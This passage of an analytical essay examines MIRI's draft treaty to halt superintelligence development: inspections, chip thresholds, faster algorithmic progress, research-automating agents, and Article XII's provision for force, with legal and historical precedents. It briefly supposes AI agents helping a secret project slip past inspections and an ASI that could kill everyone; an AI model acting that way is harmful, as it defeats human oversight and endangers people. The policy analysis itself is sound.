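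Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward because governments would adopt such an agreement only if many people already feared ASI, probably including some of those working on a secret project. That is plausible, but a government running one would choose discreet staff and could stop them or their families from leaving the country. The draft also leaves out payments to informants, which the team says would strengthen the incentive to come forward but which governments might see as paying citizens to defect.

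### Who can block an inspection

If a tip or a satellite image pointed to a particular site, any party could request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved it, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit.

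However, the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, so it could delay a visit even after agreeing to it. MIRI's April post says the two countries can carry out random inspections, but Article X requires credible information and the consent of both countries.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default. Under Article IX, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. MIRI's draft could adopt this voting ban, but a two-member council would then have nobody left to decide if one member accused the other. Inspections would have to go ahead automatically, or the council would need more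 members. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so even its default doesn't guarantee that states will request inspections.

The draft's fallback is national intelligence. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and the Coalition Technical Body would have to give both of them everything it collected, unfiltered. Parties would promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and not to hide forbidden work from them. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency used intelligence from member states to demand a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused, which deepened suspicion but left the inspectors unable to check what was there.

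A veto by Washington or Beijing would have much the same effect. The other government could treat the veto as a sign of guilt, but would then have to choose its response without an inspector's report. Smaller members would be worse off, because most of them have weaker intelligence services and the draft doesn't entitle them to the same data.

### When training needs fewer chips

Detection also gets harder as algorithms improve. The draft assumes that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, or ninefold in two years. A cluster of 16 H100s would then need about 81 days, rather than two years, to match what a training run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today. To keep the same margin of safety, regulators would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to fewer than two.

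MIRI's own later work suggests that the assumption was too optimistic. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen, using models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level, it fits a line through each model that reached it with less computation than any before. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

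| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time on 16 H100s after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 244 days | 81 days |
| 16-fold | 46 days | 3 days |
| 20-fold | 37 days | 2 days |
| 60-fold | 12 days | 5 hours |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three lower estimates, all roughly three- or fourfold, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued with the author about the analysis but agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress.

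These rates reflect a world where thousands of people are free to improve algorithms. The agreement would ban most of that work, so progress should slow sharply once it took effect. But the draft's limits are based on the algorithms of August 2025, and research has continued since. By December 2026, 16 H100s would already need less than six months at the threefold rate, or about two weeks at the twentyfold rate.

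Progress seems to have sped up in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of how well 13 of its models predict unseen company code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluator METR that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so this doesn't mean that training needs are falling seven times faster. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of saved-up research at once and then used computing power it already had. If larger runs account for most of the change, limits on chips would still stop the speedup, whereas better algorithms would help a secret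 project with few chips.

### AI that does the research

The draft also assumes that people can keep running existing models fairly safely. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance ASI. This would make the inspectors' job easier, because checking whether someone is training a new model is much simpler than checking what an existing one is being used for.

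That assumption looks much weaker now. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, it reported that its agents had completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Their abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at about three-quarters of the harder coding tasks involved in serving models, and people still choose what to research.

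Even so, such agents could help a secret project get around several of the draft's checks. They do research after their training is finished, so an inspector who confirmed that a data centre wasn't training anything could still miss them. They could also replace some of the scientists whom Article IX would monitor, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer who might report the project. The project would still need chips to test its ideas, and it would have to hide the chips or disguise the tests as permitted work.

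Scher and colleagues wrote that if, before a halt began, developers had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained, which would require more invasive monitoring. Inspectors might have to examine what people asked the models to do, including in confidential business and military work. If they couldn't do that reliably, Article VII would require the owners to turn the chips off, and the public would lose the existing AI services that the draft was meant to preserve.

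## The use of force against a forbidden project

If chip controls and inspections failed to stop a project, MIRI would have governments stop it by force. Yudkowsky proposed this in his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

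Some readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons. In notes added over the following days, Yudkowsky said he meant conventional strikes. He thought allies should be ready to bomb the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, but he still supported the taboo against using them first. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike a country that hadn't signed. His clarification rules out first use of nuclear weapons by the allies, but it doesn't lower the risk that the data centre's owner would use them.

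The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It* kept the idea. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes the book's call for a coalition to destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments should make the threat so clear that they never have to carry it out. If a country continued anyway, the two writers would accept limited military action, or even a war if that country chose to escalate.

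Yudkowsky defended the proposal again in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that attacking one executive or company cannot stop AI, because others would carry on the work. A law backed by states could apply everywhere, and people could learn what it forbids and avoid force by complying. He imagines North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should explain that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond to a strike with a nuclear attack, since it would not survive the retaliation, but if it refused to shut the site down, he would have the strike go ahead despite that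 risk.

### What Article XII would allow

Article XII of the draft agreement would let any single party take a "Protective Action", such as sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing its hardware. The party would need credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the agreement, was working toward ASI or about to start. It would not need permission from the Executive Council.

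Force is meant to be a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives commanders wide discretion. The attacker could not use the attack to take territory, overthrow a government or extract resources. As soon as security allowed, it would also have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.

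The attack would end when the coalition certified that the forbidden work had stopped, when the target verifiably gave up or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decided that the threat was over. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would then review the attack. If it found the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it could call for sanctions on the attacker or recommend Protective Actions against it. But the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself, just as it could veto an inspection.

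The evidence requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds, because unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to be aimed at ASI. A country outside the agreement could become a target by training a model slightly above the Strict Threshold, even if the model was meant only for translation. Whether bombing that country would be lawful under the draft would depend on how the attacker interpreted "necessary and proportionate".

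Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They wrote theirs down because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because an explicit article can also contain limits on misuse. Yudkowsky gives a historical reason, citing one view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the polite wording of British warnings for weakness.

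### An alliance against a shared threat

Most comparisons with arms control start from nuclear nonproliferation, in which a few countries keep a dangerous technology and try to stop others from getting it. MIRI thinks this comparison is a poor fit because its agreement would also bind the countries leading in AI. *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, in which rivals join forces against something that threatens them all. Britain and the Soviet Union did so against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

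The comparison helps explain why Washington and Beijing might cooperate without trusting each other. It also changes the purpose of force from deterrence to prevention. MIRI expects some powerful actors to be so attracted by ASI that no threat would deter them, so the coalition would have to make their projects impossible. This fits poorly with the draft's emphasis on deterrence, though a government could reasonably threaten first and act if the threat failed.

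MIRI admits that critics could question whether the threat from ASI is clear, external or possible to defeat. Its historical examples also suggest that a coalition might not hold together for the decades a halt could require. The longest-lived coalition on its list, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years by MIRI's dates, and the two sides then resumed fighting each other. Those allies could also see enemy armies, whereas members of a successful halt would be guarding against a machine that nobody had built.

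### Whether an attack would be legal

A treaty cannot by itself make it legal to attack an outsider. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a non-party that trained a large model would not be breaching it. But *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* notes that all states are parties to the UN Charter, and Article 2(4) bans the use of force against other states. The International Court of Justice has said that this ban and the right of self-defence apply whatever weapons a state uses, so a conventional strike would need a legal justification just as a nuclear one would.

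Article XII relies on self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers think this also covers an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the test that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed an American steamer, the Caroline, in 1837. Under that test, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Others reject any self-defence before an attack begins.

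A training run would have trouble passing even Webster's test, because it isn't an attack, its owners may not want to hurt anyone, and the danger could be years away. The draft argues that ASI threatens so much, so quickly, that states may have to act first. If MIRI is right about extinction, waiting for the attack would be pointless. But if a rule let each state decide which distant dangers justified bombing, governments with much worse evidence could use it too.

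Members could consent to force in advance. The African Union's members have given it a right to intervene in their countries in cases such as genocide. Their leaders must make that decision collectively, whereas Article XII would let one party decide alone. The strongest legal basis for force against a non-party would be authorisation by the UN Security Council, which can order military action under Chapter VII of the Charter. The draft suggests appealing to the council but does not require its approval, presumably because any of the five permanent members could veto it.

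### Osirak, Iraq and Iran

Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent for striking an outsider. He thinks that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter agreed that Israel was right to strike but objected that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. The UN Security Council, including the United States, had unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter.

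The strike may not even have slowed Iraq down. In a 2011 study of the Iraqi programme, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons capability before the attack, without a firm commitment to build a bomb. The attack spurred Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A country whose declared data centre had been bombed might likewise move its remaining chips into small hidden clusters, which are the hardest for inspectors to find. But it would find it harder than Iraq did to expand the secret effort, as long as the coalition controlled the supply of new chips.

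Scher and colleagues also cite Operation Desert Fox, the four-day American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded, citing weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. This history is worrying for an agreement that would let a single government judge the evidence. Aerial images reveal less about a server hall than about a missile site, and outsiders could not easily tell a forbidden training run from permitted work.

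Article XII's ban on conquest and regime change is supposed to prevent such pretexts. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that a government's public promise is credible only if the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The main formal penalty for abusing Article XII would be a reprimand or sanctions from a council on which the most likely attackers have a veto.

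Iran is the most recent case. The American-Israeli computer worm Stuxnet destroyed many of its uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban. The bombing seriously damaged the programme and, by the Pentagon's estimate, set it back by up to two years. But Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July, and the agency's inspectors left. Some later returned to undamaged sites, but in November 2025 they still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants. The agency also could not verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

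The strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program but left inspectors knowing much less about it. For MIRI's agreement, a delay would not be worth that loss, because the agreement depends on knowing where the chips are. The fighting also did not stay limited for long. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026.

*Data Center Warfare* describes Iranian strikes on data centres that serve American companies, intended to punish those companies and to threaten more attacks if Iran's demands were not met. The strikes are little evidence of whether bombing can stop an AI project, because that was not their aim. But a country attacked under Article XII could retaliate in a similar way, by striking the declared facilities where the draft would gather most of the world's AI chips. These facilities are large, fixed and dependent on outside power and water.

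Scher and colleagues say they cite precedents to show that governments can take such measures, not that the measures will succeed. The historical record supports that narrower claim.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect governments to attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says they would do so because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and a state that kept control could threaten its rivals' survival. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* says the expected attacks range from hacking to strikes on data centres and their power supplies.

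MIRI agrees that states would act against a rival's AI project, but its *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the MAIM plan unstable. Hendrycks has suggested that a fleet of AIs doing fully automated AI research could be the trigger for sabotage. MIRI thinks this is far too late, since such a fleet might improve itself before anyone could respond. It is also hard to tell when a country has reached that stage. AI takes over research gradually, as OpenAI's figures for its own agents show, and no single month's progress looks like a reason for war. Rivals could demand inspections under threat of attack, but without inspections they might not know when to make the threat.

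MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and a country's AI chips may be of several kinds and spread over many sites. An analyst who later modelled airstrikes on American and Chinese AI hardware reached a similar conclusion. In the model, even striking dozens of data centres and chip factories in the last year before ASI delayed ASI by no more than three years, partly because the targeted government could give its surviving chips to its best laboratory.

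MIRI's remedy is to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which other states can see. The draft agreement partly does this, but it has the same weakness against a country that already owns many chips. Force would work best against a state that had few chips and could not replace them, but that state would probably be the easiest to stop by other means.

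Another difference is that under MAIM, the countries making the threats could keep developing AI as long as they stayed short of the trigger, and each would have reason to go as close to it as possible. Under MIRI's agreement they would have stopped, so a government threatened with attack would at least know that its accusers were not using the time to overtake it. MIRI's David Abecassis has argued, like some other critics, that governments may lack the foresight to threaten a racing rival in time. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that national security officials will understand the stakes, though MIRI's own plan would require them to understand even sooner.

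### Threatening a nuclear power

In 2023 a critic on an online forum imagined China applying the proposal to the United States. In this scenario, Xi Jinping declares AI an existential threat and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of compliance below 1 percent, arguing that the US government would suspect a bluff, fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums, and probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. China would then have to back down or risk nuclear war.

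Under Yudkowsky's plan, by contrast, several powers would make the threat together, well in advance, after accepting the same limits themselves. That makes compliance less humiliating and a bluff less likely. The critic also considered this version and expected a nuclear-armed holdout to respond in much the same way.

Whether the coalition should carry out the threat depends on how dangerous the particular data centre is. Suppose a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and a strike has an even chance of stopping the project for good. A strike then saves lives on average only if it is less likely to start a nuclear war than the project is to kill everyone. The chance that the project kills everyone is the chance that it builds ASI multiplied by the chance that the ASI then kills everyone.

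| Chance the project builds ASI | Chance that ASI kills everyone | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

The assumptions in the middle row are close to MIRI's view of ASI, but they still justify only a one-in-twenty risk, because one training run above the limit may well not produce ASI. A strike that only delayed the project would justify less risk. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept more, since the survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild. Yudkowsky would add that if a country could protect a forbidden project by threatening nuclear war, other nuclear powers could do the same, and the halt would collapse.

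Patell and Guest think that a rival might risk nuclear escalation if it believed American AI threatened its survival, but they note that researchers disagree greatly about how likely a rival is to attack. A threat made out of fear is convincing only if the other side can see the fear, and so far neither Washington nor Beijing has acted as though it feared ASI in this way.

The threat of force would be least convincing against the agreement's two leaders, the United States and China. Germany or Japan would have the right under Article XII to bomb an American data centre, but almost certainly never would. Each leader is the only country that could plausibly use force to stop the other, so enforcement would mean one nuclear superpower attacking the other's territory. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to take limited military action against a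 rogue project. But a breach by either leader would show that its government had stopped fearing ASI, or had come to fear its rival more.
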